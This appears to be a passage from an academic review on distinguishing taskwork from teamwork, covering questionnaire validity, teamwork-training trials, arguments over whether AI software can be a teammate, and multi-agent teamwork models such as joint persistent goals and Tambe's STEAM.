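Differences between samples suggest that the questionnaire explains at least part of the high correlations between processes. In the 128 supermarket teams, listed in the table as workplace teams, members rated transition processes weeks before the rest, and transition and interpersonal processes correlated at only 0.17. Action and interpersonal processes, which members rated at the same time, correlated at 0.92. The delay may not account for the whole difference, because supermarkets differ from laboratories in many ways and a team's teamwork can change in a few weeks. But Mathieu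 and colleagues also point to two studies that did not depend on members' ratings in this way. In one, researchers interviewed team leaders about planning, and trained observers then coded recordings of a simulated flight. In the other, coders read the teams' communication logs. In both, the processes correlated much less strongly than in the surveys.

Another weakness of the supermarket data is that only about 2% of the variation in coordination ratings was between teams, compared with 17% in the classroom and laboratory teams that answered the same questions. The supermarket workers mostly agreed with their own teammates, so Mathieu and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that nearly everyone gave similar ratings, whichever team they were in. The ratings may describe supermarket teams in general quite accurately, but they are of little use for telling well-coordinated teams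 from badly coordinated ones.

Members' ratings distinguish teamwork from at least one emergent state. Mathieu and colleagues compared their teamwork questionnaire with a measure of team empowerment, which combines potency with members' beliefs that their work is meaningful, that they have discretion over it and that it matters to the organisation. Treating teamwork and empowerment as two separate qualities fitted the answers better than treating them as one, but the correlation between them was 0.74 in 64 teams at a multinational mining company and 0.83 in 210 health care teams. On these figures, members distinguish what their team does from how empowered it is more clearly than they distinguish action processes from interpersonal processes.

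### Shared knowledge of the task and of the team

Some researchers have looked for the divide between taskwork and teamwork in members' shared mental models, which can be about the task or the team. Lim and Klein (2006) summarise the theory that people with similar models can anticipate one another's responses, and so can coordinate when there is no time to talk. A drone crew's task model would include how speed affects a photograph, while its team model would include who needs to know that the speed is about to change. If taskwork and teamwork are distinct, agreement about one might help a crew in a way that agreement about the other does not.

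Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, measured both kinds of agreement in 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a PC combat flight simulator. Each student separately judged how concepts related to each other, two at a time. The researchers turned these judgements into networks and calculated how similar teammates' networks were. Pairs with more similar task models later had better team processes and performance, as did pairs with more similar team models. Once the researchers accounted for team processes, agreement had no further detectable link with performance. This fits the idea that shared knowledge helps by changing how teammates work together, though 56 pairs are too few to rule out a smaller direct effect.

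Both kinds of agreement helped, but this does not show that each contributed something the other lacked. Mathieu et al. found a clearer contrast in a study of 422 air traffic controllers in 43 working Navy teams. Teams whose members had more similar task models were more effective. Similar team models were not associated with effectiveness on their own, but the combination of similar task and team models was. Apparently, agreeing on how the team works was more useful to controllers who also agreed on the job. The two kinds of knowledge therefore do not seem interchangeable, but the value of one may depend on the other. If so, it would be hard to study a crew's teamwork without considering how well the crew understands its task.

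The broader link between knowledge and teamwork has stronger support. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies and found strong positive relationships between team cognition and team processes. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) found that these results held in more recent research. These findings are also correlational, so a team's shared knowledge may result from good communication.

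### Trials of teamwork training

The best evidence that teamwork affects performance comes from trials in which some teams received teamwork training and others did not. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) pooled 72 such interventions from 51 articles, with 8,439 participants. It excluded interventions that also trained taskwork, so any improvement was unlikely to come from better technical skill. A simulator course for surgeons, for example, qualified only if it clearly taught working together and not surgical technique.

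McEwan and colleagues found that the training improved teamwork by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (a measure of how widely teams' scores are spread) and performance by 0.92. A few extreme results inflated both averages, and a hospital emergency department study was an outlier on both outcomes. Without the outliers, the effects were 0.55 for teamwork and 0.58 for performance. An effect of 0.58 would put the average trained team ahead of about 72% of untrained teams. Results still varied considerably between trials, more than chance would explain.

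Training by lecture had no clear effect on teamwork (0.19), while workshops (0.50), reviews of the team's own work (0.64) and simulations (0.78) all improved it. Only four interventions relied mainly on lectures, so the exact ranking means little, but practice plausibly helps more than lectures do.

The trials provide less evidence about how training works. McEwan and colleagues sorted the interventions by whether they targeted preparation, execution, reflection or relations between members. The effects on performance were almost the same for all four, between 0.52 and 0.60, and many programmes trained several of these at once. Interventions that targeted only one had practically no effect on teamwork (0.05) but a sizeable one on performance (0.61). This is odd if training improves performance by improving the behaviour it targets. The most likely explanation is that the two figures come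 from largely different trials, since most studies measured only one of the outcomes. The teamwork figure is also based on only six interventions. The pooled trials therefore do not show that training improves results by improving teamwork.

Most of the evidence on performance also comes from teams with little history. Of the 45 interventions left after outliers were removed, 25 took place in laboratories and 39 involved newly formed teams. The trials compared these teams with teams that received no teamwork training, so they do not establish whether time spent on teamwork helps more than the same time spent on the task itself. Mete (2020), in *After Action Reviews in Teams*, noted that research on reviews had neglected this question, and set up a comparison between reviews focused on teamwork and reviews focused on taskwork.

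A later synthesis, *Meta-Analytic Investigations of Team Development Interventions and Effectiveness* (Begerowski, 2024), used network meta-analysis, which can rank several interventions even when few trials have compared them directly. Team debriefs, or reviews, ranked above both team training and team charters, which are written agreements about how members will work together. Begerowski treats the ranking as exploratory because the method is new to research on organisations.

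Individual trials illustrate how hard it is to turn better scores into better results. *Team training in the real world* describes a trial that randomised whole teams in rural Children's Advocacy Centers. Trained staff knew more about teamwork afterwards, but at the start of the trial such knowledge had not correlated with their use of teamwork skills, and six teams were too few to test whether the teams worked better. *Flipped Classroom* describes a randomised trial in which some teams received interactive material to study before a resuscitation course. These teams were rated higher for leadership and task handling but not for teamwork, and their measured cardiopulmonary resuscitation was no better.

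### What members' ratings cannot show

Members know things about their team that observers cannot see, and Mathieu and colleagues consider them among the best sources on how teammates get along. But a team's later results can affect how members rate its planning, and most of the studies that Mathieu and colleagues reviewed measured all the processes in a single session. If a struggling team gives its planning low ratings, such a survey cannot show whether the planning was poor.

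The link between teamwork and results looks stronger when the same people report on both. In a meta-analysis of innovation at work, Hulsheger et al. (2009) found that team characteristics were considerably more strongly related to members' own reports of innovation than to independent ratings or objective criteria. But self-ratings do not always produce larger effects. In the trials that McEwan and colleagues pooled, training had an effect on teamwork of 0.80 when outsiders rated it and 0.38 when members did. Trained members may judge themselves by a higher standard, or some outside raters may have known which teams had taken the course.

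The wording of the questions is also a problem, because they are about how far the team "actively works" at something. A crew that never quarrels might truthfully answer "very little" when asked whether it works hard to minimise conflict, and so score lower than a crew that spends half its briefing keeping the peace.

When the pilot is software, it is also unclear whom the questions are about. A navigator rating how far "our team" assists "each other when help is needed" may be thinking of all three members or only the two humans. If the navigator includes the software and the photographer does not, the researcher will average answers to two different questions. If both leave it out, their answers may agree closely, and the score will look reliable even though it omits one of the three members. Low scores are also ambiguous, since "not at all" in answer to a question about managing stress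 could mean that the crew neglects its members or that the software has no stress to manage.

A researcher could instead ask about each pair of members, for example how well the photographer and the software coordinate. This would make clear whom each answer describes, but the questionnaire would need new tests, because every team in the 2020 analysis was human and answers about software might not fall into the same three categories. Researchers could study action processes without the questionnaire by using recordings and message logs, and Mathieu and colleagues already recommend observation for fast-moving work such as surgery. Interpersonal processes are harder to measure because researchers depend most on members' own reports for them, and some of the questions, such as whether teammates "show respect for one another", are the hardest to answer about software.

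## Arguments over whether a machine can take part in teamwork

Under a literal reading of the definition of taskwork, a software pilot is part of the crew's equipment, however well it works with the crew. Researchers disagree about whether it must always be equipment or can become a teammate.

### What the definitions rule out

The wording dates from 1997, when the machines in a crew's workplace were mostly consoles, displays and autopilots. It lists machines alongside tasks, tools and systems, which are things that members work on or with. It seems to describe the teams of its day, and it gives no reason why a machine with its own position could not do teamwork. Some newer definitions include machines in teamwork, such as one quoted by Lyons and colleagues that defines autonomy as technology that can do both the taskwork and the teamwork of a human teammate. Autonomous software can then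 do teamwork by definition, but this does not help anyone find out whether a particular program will level the drone out in time for the next picture.

The 2001 definition of team process raises a more serious difficulty. The software clearly acts interdependently with its teammates, but the definition also requires its acts to serve a collective goal. On a weak reading, the software meets this condition if it chooses altitudes and speeds according to how many good pictures the crew will get, while a strong reading also requires it to care about the pictures.

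Researchers who studied only human teams rarely had to choose between these readings. If a navigator found the photographs boring and worked only for the pay, most observers would still count the navigator's planning as teamwork, which favours the weak reading. The strong reading is more appealing for processes such as motivation. Much of the argument about machines depends on which reading people have in mind.

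### The case for transfer

In *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, the editorial of a journal issue on the subject, Funke, Lyons and colleagues (2022) write that there is "good reason to believe" that the factors that govern human teamwork will also influence human-machine teamwork. They stress that this is their view "at the present", because the research needed to establish it has barely begun. They also argue that a team's success depends on how well members integrate their separate efforts, not just on the sum of their abilities.

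That argument is about the structure of the work, so it applies to people and machines alike. The photographer's altitude limits still have to reach whatever is flying the aircraft. A team that includes machines therefore still needs coordination, but may achieve it through different acts. An engineer could connect the camera to the flight software so that the limits pass between them automatically, and nobody would then have to send the message that a good human photographer sends.

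Lyons and colleagues base their expectation on three features of good human teams. Members share an intent to pursue the team's goals, have similar mental models, and communicate. Shared intent matters in human teams partly because of social loafing, where members work less hard when others can cover for them. Software has no reason to loaf, but its teammates still need to know what it is trying to do. If the drone leaves its planned route, the navigator needs to know whether the software is avoiding a storm or malfunctioning. Lyons and colleagues cite a study in which people complied twice as often with a planner's proposal to reroute a drone when they could see the reason for it. In the same study, an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared, perhaps because people who could see the reason no longer had to rely on trust. If so, people needed to understand the machine's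 intent as they would a human teammate's, but the role of trust changed.

They also argue that people bring social habits to close cooperation with machines, and that these habits evolved through foraging and fighting in groups. If people treat software as a teammate, some findings about how people treat teammates should apply to it. In an early experiment that supports this premise, *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) found that telling people they were interdependent with a computer led them to feel that they were on a team with it. The study, which had 56 participants, provides evidence about how people respond to a computer but does not establish that the computer was any good at teamwork.

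Engineers can also make a more modest use of research on human teams, as a specification for what to build. Funke and colleagues describe a review by Stowers and colleagues (2021) of computer science techniques that could make machines better at the competencies teams need. An engineer who builds software that backs up its teammates because good human crews do so is making a reasonable guess about what will help, and can test it afterwards.

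*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, also uses role and interdependence to decide whether an AI system can be a team member. It argues that "teammate" does not imply anything human, since people and animals make good teams. Animals have narrow specialities and work with people through signals and behavioural cues instead of language. According to the report, they have a "theory of behaviour", an understanding of what their human partners do in a given context, but are not thought to have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. A search dog, for example, can help its handler without knowing what the handler believes about the missing person.

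Human-animal teams are good evidence that teamwork does not require a human mind. But a dog is a poor guide to software in some respects, since it gets tired, enjoys praise and can dislike a new handler. If human-animal teams are the better model for human-AI teams, as the committee suggests they may be, it is less obvious why findings about all-human teams should be the ones that carry over. Whether models of either kind of team are appropriate for human-AI teams is unknown, and the committee lists this as a research gap.

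### The case against

Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014) wrote *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* for the designers of nuclear control rooms. They criticize attempts to make automation a "team player" for relying on "popular notions" of teamwork and paying too little attention to how human teams work. They derived seven principles from the literature on human teams and compared each with the known limits of automation. For example, members of good teams believe in the idea of a team, have good leaders, and help members who are struggling. Automation does not perform better when people appeal to team spirit or lead it well, and it is poor at noticing when a person needs help. Joe and colleagues conclude that the principles do not translate well to teams that include machines.

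Some of these objections are weaker today. In 2014, automation in control rooms exchanged information in fixed formats and could not adapt to situations its designers had not considered. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI agents on six levels. The lower levels resemble the automation of 2014, but the fourth consists of agents built on large language models that can reason, remember and reflect, and the fifth adds learning and generalisation. A navigator can ask such an agent an unexpected question in plain English and get a useful answer.

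Progress in AI does less to answer the objection about responsibility. Joe and colleagues argue that designers can give automation the authority to act, but that humans always remain responsible, and that automation does not care about the consequences of its actions. This is a good reason to keep some decisions away from software, but it does not show that software cannot do teamwork, because answering for the result is not one of the ten processes. If the software warns the navigator about a speed restriction, the warning is just as useful whether or not anyone could blame the software for leaving it out.

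A machine's lack of feelings can also be an advantage. Joe and colleagues attribute most of the problems of human teams to human frailties, including the effects of motives and emotions on performance, which they note automated agents do not necessarily share. Their principle about belief in the team is also less demanding than it sounds, because they allow that members may cooperate after being told that their pay depends on it. They do not consider their conclusion a "showstopper". Where automation cannot imitate a human teammate, they want designers to achieve the same result another way.

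A deeper objection is that the theories themselves assume human members. In *Integrating artificial intelligence into team decision‐making*, Carter and Wynne (2024) argue that team theories are "fundamentally psychosocial" and that AI disrupts this context by adding an actor that is not human. A theory that explains the effect of encouragement through confidence and effort does not apply to encouraging something that has neither. This is a strong argument against assuming that causal findings about human teams also hold for teams that include AI. It is a weaker argument against using the vocabulary of the 2001 framework, which defines processes as acts. Much of the psychology also still applies, because the navigator and the photographer are still people and still affect each other. Carter and Wynne combine team theory with research on how people work with technology, and propose which relationships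 and side effects a theory of mixed teams should include.

In 2025, Richter and Schwabe answered such doubts differently. They accept that AI lacks consciousness and humanlike intentions, but argue that effective teamwork depends on the complementary contributions of people and AI as well as mutual understanding. This is true, but such contributions can be pure taskwork, like those of a reliable autopilot that complements its pilot very well. To show that software does teamwork, one would have to identify contributions that help the other team members coordinate their work.

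In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build tools. Experiments by Clifford Nass and his team at Stanford showed that people respond socially to computers designed to seem human. Shneiderman uses the term "Nass's fallacy" for the inference that designers should therefore make machines social. Nass himself grew more sceptical, and in a later paper with Victoria Groom, which Shneiderman quotes, he wrote that "robots fail as teammates". Groom and Nass reasoned that calling a robot a teammate encourages people to expect it to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it does not. This is compatible with the 1996 experiment, since people may readily feel they are on a team with a machine and then be disappointed by what it does.

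Shneiderman also thinks the idea of a teammate leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do better. He describes a project in which a rescue robot sent its operators written descriptions of its video images, although the images would have conveyed more detail faster. The same could happen on the drone crew if the software pilot sent the navigator sentences about an approaching storm instead of showing it on the map. Shneiderman prefers the term "tele-bots" for devices that people control, even when the devices do a lot automatically.

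The National Academies committee agrees that giving AI systems humanlike features is misleading, because such features encourage people to treat the systems as human. But it denies that having an AI teammate means giving up control, since who controls whom is a separate decision. It distinguishes roles in taskwork, such as flying and navigating, from roles in teamwork, such as being in command. Software could therefore fly the drone while the navigator had the final say.

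Shneiderman accepts that users may call their computers teammates, and objects mainly to designers who use human teams as their model. His examples avoid the hardest cases. The da Vinci surgical robot moves as the surgeon guides it, so it has no separate work to coordinate with anyone else's. Software that flies a drone while two people do other jobs does have separate work, which would still have to be timed to fit theirs if the software were called a tele-bot.

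### Designing for interdependence

Some researchers think the important question is who depends on whom, and for what. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues start from what people do when they act together. They point out that people seldom state their agreement to work together, and rely on subtle signals that a partner is still taking part. Partners may acknowledge a signal, show how they understood it, and show that they are getting ready for what comes next. If the photographer asks for 1,500 feet, a human pilot might do all three by replying "fifteen hundred, descending after this turn". A green tick on the screen would only acknowledge the request, so the photographer would not know whether to prepare the camera.

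Shneiderman also cites this paper to support his own position. He lists predictability, controllability and the ability to negotiate about goals among the ten challenges, and notes that Klein, Woods and colleagues offered them partly as "cautionary tales" about technology that disrupts coordination. Both critics and supporters of machine teammates can use the list, which suggests that it does not depend on whether the machine counts as a team member.

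In related work by the same group, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that coordination depends on participants being able to predict one another's attitudes and actions. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say designers should build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to step in. Researchers can test both properties without a theory of the machine's mind. For example, a researcher could pause a mission, ask the navigator where the software will turn next, and compare the answer with what the software does.

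In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues put interdependence at the centre of a method they call coactive design. Many earlier proposals, such as function allocation, focus on dividing the work between people and machines. The National Academies committee explains that this is not enough, because it settles who does what but leaves out how each job depends on the others. If a designer assigns altitude to the software and the camera to the photographer, the photographer still needs to know when the altitude is about to change, and the software needs data on which altitudes the camera can tolerate. A designer who starts with interdependence would identify these needs first, and then decide what the software has to display, accept and explain.

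Asking how a machine changes teamwork can be more useful than arguing over whether it is a team member, as a case from nuclear power shows. Joe and colleagues describe a study by Roth and O'Hara of a computerised system for emergency procedures, which crews used in a training simulator. The system retrieved data, worked out the logic of each step and kept track of the crew's place in the procedure. This saved so much work that one person could follow the procedure alone. The other operators felt out of the loop and were unsure what to do, which neither the designers nor the plant's staff had expected. Nobody would call the system a teammate, but it changed the crew's teamwork by making some of it unnecessary.

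Interdependence is hard to fault as a guide to design, but it is less useful for answering questions about transfer. A designer who follows it would learn what the navigator needs from the software, but not whether more backup from the software would lead to better photographs. The concept also stays fairly close to the older vocabulary, since seeing what a partner is doing, redirecting it and preparing for its next move are much like monitoring and coordination.

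### The ten processes with software as the pilot

In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) use the 2001 Marks list of team processes in a framework for managing people's trust in AI teammates. They find plausible parallels for planning, monitoring and coordination, but warn against assuming that human team processes will carry over in any meaningful way. They call for experiments on versions of these processes adapted to mixed teams.

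Parallels between human and machine teamwork can apply the name of a team process to a different activity. One proposed parallel compares planning to training the human and programming the machine before the two start work. But engineers program the machine, often long before there is a crew. When a human crew plans, its members agree on a route for the next mission and can change it if one of them objects.

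A better test is to keep the activity fixed and ask what it requires of whoever is in the pilot's position. It might require a model of the other members, a stake in the goal, or feelings. Or it might be enough for the software to do the right things at the right times, regardless of what goes on inside it.

| Process | What it demands of the pilot | Could behaviour alone meet the demand? |
|---|---|---|
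| Mission analysis | A model of the task and of what teammates can do | Yes |
| Goal specification | A stake in the goal, at least for its broad aims | For subgoals |
| Strategy formulation and planning | A model of the task and of how teammates will act | Yes, if the others can challenge the plan |
| Monitoring progress toward goals | A record of the goal and of what remains | Yes |
| Systems monitoring | Knowledge of which readings matter to whom | Yes |
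| Team monitoring and backup | A model of teammates' work and of when they need help | Largely |
| Coordination | A model of what each teammate needs, and when | Yes, but this is difficult |
| Conflict management | A model of others' aims, and a willingness to give way | For disagreements about the task |
| Motivation and confidence building | Credibility with teammates, and perhaps a shared stake | In part |
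| Affect management | Recognition of others' feelings, and perhaps feelings of its own | In part |

#### Before take-off

Mission analysis requires knowledge more than commitment. The software could calculate that the drone cannot reach two of the twelve targets in time, or that this photographer usually needs a second pass when the light is poor. If the analysis is correct and reaches the others while they can still use it, there is no obvious reason not to call it mission analysis.

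Goal specification is harder because it requires judging, for example, that good pictures matter more than avoiding console warnings, and software has no stake in the outcome. It could still work out what would be lost with each choice, or rank subgoals by a rule that humans had approved. Gao and colleagues insist that humans should set the fundamental goals however capable the AI is, but this is a claim about who should have authority, not about whether software can choose well. Specifying a team's goals also requires less of a stake than this objection suggests. Lyons and colleagues note that a team's parent organisation sets its overall objectives and leaves the team to work out more immediate ones, so a human drone crew, for example, does not normally decide what its photographs are for.

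In planning, the software could propose a route, prepare alternatives and recalculate when a new target comes in. The question is whether the result is the crew's plan or just an output the crew must accept. If the navigator can see why the route goes north and make the software change it, the exchange is much like a briefing between people.

#### During the mission

Software may well be better than people at monitoring progress and systems, since it can check the fuel continuously, while people lose interest. But we can't identify a teammate from this behaviour alone; we also need to know about roles. A warning light that comes on when fuel is low informs the crew at the right moment, yet nobody wants to count it as a member. The software pilot differs from the light because it has a position on the crew and uses the fuel reading to adjust its own part of the work.

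To back up a teammate, the software has to detect that the teammate is in difficulty. It could do much of this with only a theory of behaviour. If the navigator usually sends the limits a minute before each target, the software could send a reminder when they are late, without representing anything about the navigator's state of mind. But the best response depends on the reason for the delay. A reminder helps a navigator who has forgotten but irritates one who is waiting for a better fuel estimate. The National Academies committee says researchers still need to understand the limitations of teammates that have a theory of behaviour but no theory of mind.

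When software backs up a teammate by taking over a task, control has to pass from one to the other. Gao and colleagues describe a classification of these transfers by who starts them and who ends up in control. In a takeover, the AI passes control to a person because it cannot cope. In a handover, a person gives control to the AI. In an override, whoever starts the transfer takes control, and they report that AI systems rarely do this to people. The reason may be responsibility more than ability. A human pilot who seized the photographer's controls would have to explain it afterwards, whereas a designer has to decide in advance when software may do so.

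Coordination is the process for which behaviour alone should most clearly be enough, because it consists of getting the order and timing of actions right. If the drone is level whenever the photographer needs it to be, it doesn't matter whether the software understands photography. But that behaviour can be hard to produce. The National Academies committee discusses a drone experiment in which a software pilot could communicate but did not anticipate what its teammates needed to know, which slowed the crew down. The committee thinks coordinating as well as a good basketball team would require a very deep model of the human members, including how they vary from day to day. A short list of rules might produce the right behaviour on a quiet mission, but producing it on every mission may require something that functions much like an understanding of people.

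#### Conflict, motivation and emotion

Joe and colleagues say that automation has no sense of conflict resolution, but resolving conflicts about the task may require only a way to show where two plans clash and a rule for giving way. Even software without feelings can calculate that one order of targets is best when the navigator prefers another. It could then explain the difference, suggest a compromise and accept the navigator's decision.

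In a personal conflict, however, such as the navigator and the photographer blaming each other for a missed picture, the software could propose a fixed order for passing on the limits, which would prevent the next argument. It is hard to predict whether they would accept it as a peacemaker. They might find it impartial because it has no side, or irrelevant because it has nothing at stake. Lyons and colleagues point out that autonomous systems, unlike people, do not judge others, and think this could make members more willing to guess or to report something uncomfortable. For example, a photographer might admit a mistake to the software sooner than to an angry navigator.

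Human teammates do not need to raise the software's confidence, and their encouragement has no effect on it, but it can still encourage them. If it reports that the crew already has more good pictures than on its first mission, that fact is encouraging whoever supplies it. But when a human pilot says "we can get the rest", the pilot also commits to trying. The software makes no such commitment by saying the same words, and a photographer who knows that the software praises every crew will probably discount them.

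Malte Jung, who studies emotion in engineering teams, argues in Stanford Magazine's *Will They Eat Our Lunch* that emotions are essential to how well a team performs, and that autonomous robots will not be accepted and effective as members until they have, at some level, "some heart". But the importance of emotions to a team does not by itself show that robots need them. Emotions may be essential because the human members have them, and software could help by recognising that the photographer is frustrated and holding back messages that can wait. However, people may find a calm pilot reassuring partly because the pilot has as much to lose as they do. If so, the same words from software will reassure them less, however well timed. It would take experiments to find out which effect matters more.

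### Replacing "interpersonal" with "transaction"

Gao and colleagues respond to the difficulty by replacing the interpersonal processes with "team transaction", because dealings between a human and an AI "cannot be strictly classified" as interpersonal when the AI is not a person. In their model, team transaction connects a mixed team's inputs with its outcomes, along with team cognition, team control and team relationship. Cognition corresponds roughly to the transition processes and control to the action processes, while relationship consists mainly of trust. They do not want mixed teams to imitate human ones, and suggest that working with AI may avoid some of the ambiguity and problems of rank that arise between people.

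The new term lets a researcher study exchanges between the navigator and the software without first deciding whether software can be part of a relationship. However, it also changes what the category covers. Gao and colleagues use "transaction" mostly for communication, which is not one of the ten processes but a means of carrying out nearly all of them. When the software tells the photographer that the drone is level, the 2025 model counts the message as a transaction, while the 2001 framework counts it as coordination. Conflict, motivation and emotion, which the interpersonal category was meant to cover, have no clear place in the new one, although the team still includes two people, the navigator and the photographer, who can quarrel.

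Trust researchers have translated a human concept to machines more carefully. McGrath and colleagues explain that an influential model bases trust between people on the other person's ability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence is hard to apply to machines because it seems to require good intentions. In 2004, Lee and See replaced these three qualities with the machine's performance, the suitability of its processes, and the purpose its designer intended. Each human quality has a counterpart, so researchers can test whether the counterparts predict trust.

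Each interpersonal process could be translated in the same way. For conflict management, a researcher could record whether the software reveals that its plan clashes with the navigator's, and whether it yields when overruled. For motivation, the researcher could record whether people keep trying after the software reports that they are behind. For affect management, the researcher could record whether the timing and tone of the software's messages leave a frustrated photographer calmer or angrier. The navigator and the photographer would still answer the original questions about each other.

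## Software agents built to do teamwork

Computer scientists have tried to program teamwork. If an engineer can write the rules for teamwork separately from the rules for the job, and reuse the teamwork rules for a different job, then the distinction between taskwork and teamwork holds for machines in at least that sense.

They did this largely without help from psychologists. Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues (2016) found in *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams* that the two fields had separately studied how to put teams together, despite their common interests. They define teamwork as "the process of performing a task by a composed and formed team", which does not distinguish it from taskwork. If programmers with different theories wrote functions that resemble the ten processes, that would be some evidence that the 2001 framework describes more than how psychologists tend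 to think. The evidence would not be fully independent, because both fields took human teams, often military ones, as their model.

### Joint commitments

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, begin with two drivers. A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the plan, but nothing in the arrangement stops him from driving off without telling B. Or B may pull over with engine trouble, and A may drive on, believing that B now recognises the road. Drivers in ordinary traffic also coordinate, by following signs and rules, but nobody would call that teamwork. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition that would explain why members of a real convoy signal to each other.

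Their answer is the joint persistent goal. It relies on mutual belief, which means that each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to achieve *p*, for a reason *q*, if they meet three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they both want *p* to become true.
3. They continue to mutually believe that each has *p* as a "weak goal", until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds.

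An agent with a weak goal either is still trying to achieve *p*, or has privately found out that *p* is true or impossible and is committed to making this mutually believed. Under the 1990 definition, the agents can also drop a goal as irrelevant once they mutually believe that *q* no longer holds, but whichever agent finds this out first has no explicit duty to tell the other. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Milind Tambe adds that duty.

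Suppose the drone crew is jointly committed to photographing the last target because headquarters wants the picture. If the photographer gets a good picture sooner than expected, they have to tell the pilot before the pilot turns for another pass. If the software pilot finds that a storm has closed the route, it can stop trying but has to tell the others. In Tambe's version, a navigator who hears that headquarters no longer wants the picture also has to tell the others.

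The weak goal solves a problem with a definition that Levesque and colleagues first considered, which required both agents to keep *p* as a goal until they agreed to stop. An agent that discovers *p* is impossible has to drop it at once, so that commitment would disappear just when the other agent most needed a message. Under the final definition, the joint goal also ends at this point, but the duty to inform the partner continues until both know. An agent therefore cannot stop work merely because it suspects that its partner has stopped. This may waste some effort, but the agent can rely on its partner to tell it if the goal is futile. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe the general trade-off as accepting the overhead of joint activity in return for being able to share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

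The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, and that an agent that decides a goal is impossible never changes its mind. A drone crew with a bad radio would violate the first assumption, and one that gave up on a goal because of a premature storm warning, then reconsidered, would violate the second.

### Shared plans

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) describes SharedPlans, an account of collaboration without a joint intention. Agents with a collaborative plan mutually believe in a "recipe", a set of steps that may still be incomplete. Each agent intends that the group do the action and that its partners succeed in their parts, and the agents have individual or shared plans for the steps. In the main example, Kate makes an appetiser, Dan makes lasagna and they make dessert together. Kate needn't know how Dan makes lasagna,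 but they can't both use the same pan at once, and they have to agree on how to make the dessert.

An agent that intends that its partners succeed has a reason to send them any information that would help, not only news that a task has ended. It may also volunteer for a job nobody has taken. However, it has to do more reasoning to work out which information its partners need.

### STEAM

Tambe turned these theories into a working program called STEAM, short for "a Shell for TEAMwork". He had built teams of software pilots that flew simulated helicopters in military exercises. In the first version, he wrote coordination rules into each mission, such as a rule that scouts report when they have finished scouting. This worked with two or three pilots. In larger exercises in 1995 and 1996, the pilots failed in ways nobody had planned for. A commander broke off an attack and flew home, leaving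 the rest of the company at the battle position. In another exercise, the only scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. Tambe added a special rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing.

With STEAM, an agent treats some activities as belonging to the whole team or to a subteam. Before the team starts such an activity, the leader broadcasts a request and each member confirms. Each agent keeps a private record of the situation and its own copy of a "team state", which lists what it thinks the whole team believes. If the private record contains a fact that would end the shared activity and the team state does not, the agent considers sending a message. This keeps a member, such as the commander, from leaving without telling anyone.

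This meets the weak reading of a collective goal. The agent needs a goal that controls its actions and a record of what its teammates know. It makes no difference to the other helicopters whether the commander cares about the mission.

STEAM also lets a programmer specify that an activity needs every role, that it needs only one of several, or that one role depends on another. If the leader of a formation crashes, the remaining agents look for a member that can lead and has no other essential role. The replacement announces the change and drops its old duties. If nobody can fill an essential role, the team gives up the activity together, so a company that loses its only scout now flies home.

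#### When to send a message

Agents that reported everything would swamp the radio, and in a war they might reveal their position. STEAM therefore compares the expected cost of silence with the cost of a message. Let τ be the probability that teammates do not already know a fact, *C*ₘ the cost to the team if they act without knowing it, and *C* the cost of sending it. The agent sends the message if

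τ × *C*ₘ > *C*

Suppose the drone has turned off its route, and there is a 20% chance that the photographer has not noticed. If a misunderstanding would waste ten minutes, staying silent wastes two minutes on average. Sending a message is equivalent to losing one minute, so the software should speak. STEAM used rough levels (low, medium and high) instead of such numbers. Its pilots did not report passing a landmark in clear weather, because everyone could see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They did report enemy tanks, even though their teammates had probably seen them, because a misunderstanding could do serious harm.

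Another version of the rule covers facts whose importance is uncertain. It counts the nuisance of a false alarm as well as the burden of sending a message, and lets the agent warn of a possible threat without telling everyone to abandon the activity.

Tambe compared this "balanced" policy with a "cautious" one that always communicated and a "reckless" one that communicated very little. In a test with four helicopters under six sets of conditions, the balanced and cautious teams completed every mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck. Balanced agents also sent more messages when visibility was poor. In a separate transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it failed when Tambe made some helicopters arrive late. The comparison helps explain why the number of messages is a poor measure of teamwork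 in human crews, since a team can send too many or too few and the right number depends on the conditions.

#### How much carried over

STEAM had 283 rules, while each agent in the attack missions had 1,575 rules in total. In the transport missions, Tambe reused all 283 and wrote no new rules for coordination or communication. In simulated football, he reused 110, or 38%. Football is a better test of generality, because the transport missions, like the attack missions, involved military helicopters in the same simulator. Fewer rules were reused in football because the players were poor at recognising what others were doing, for example that a teammate had failed to complete a pass, so they could not use the rules for noticing and repairing failures. Even if teamwork rules are general, an agent needs some skill at the task to know when they apply.

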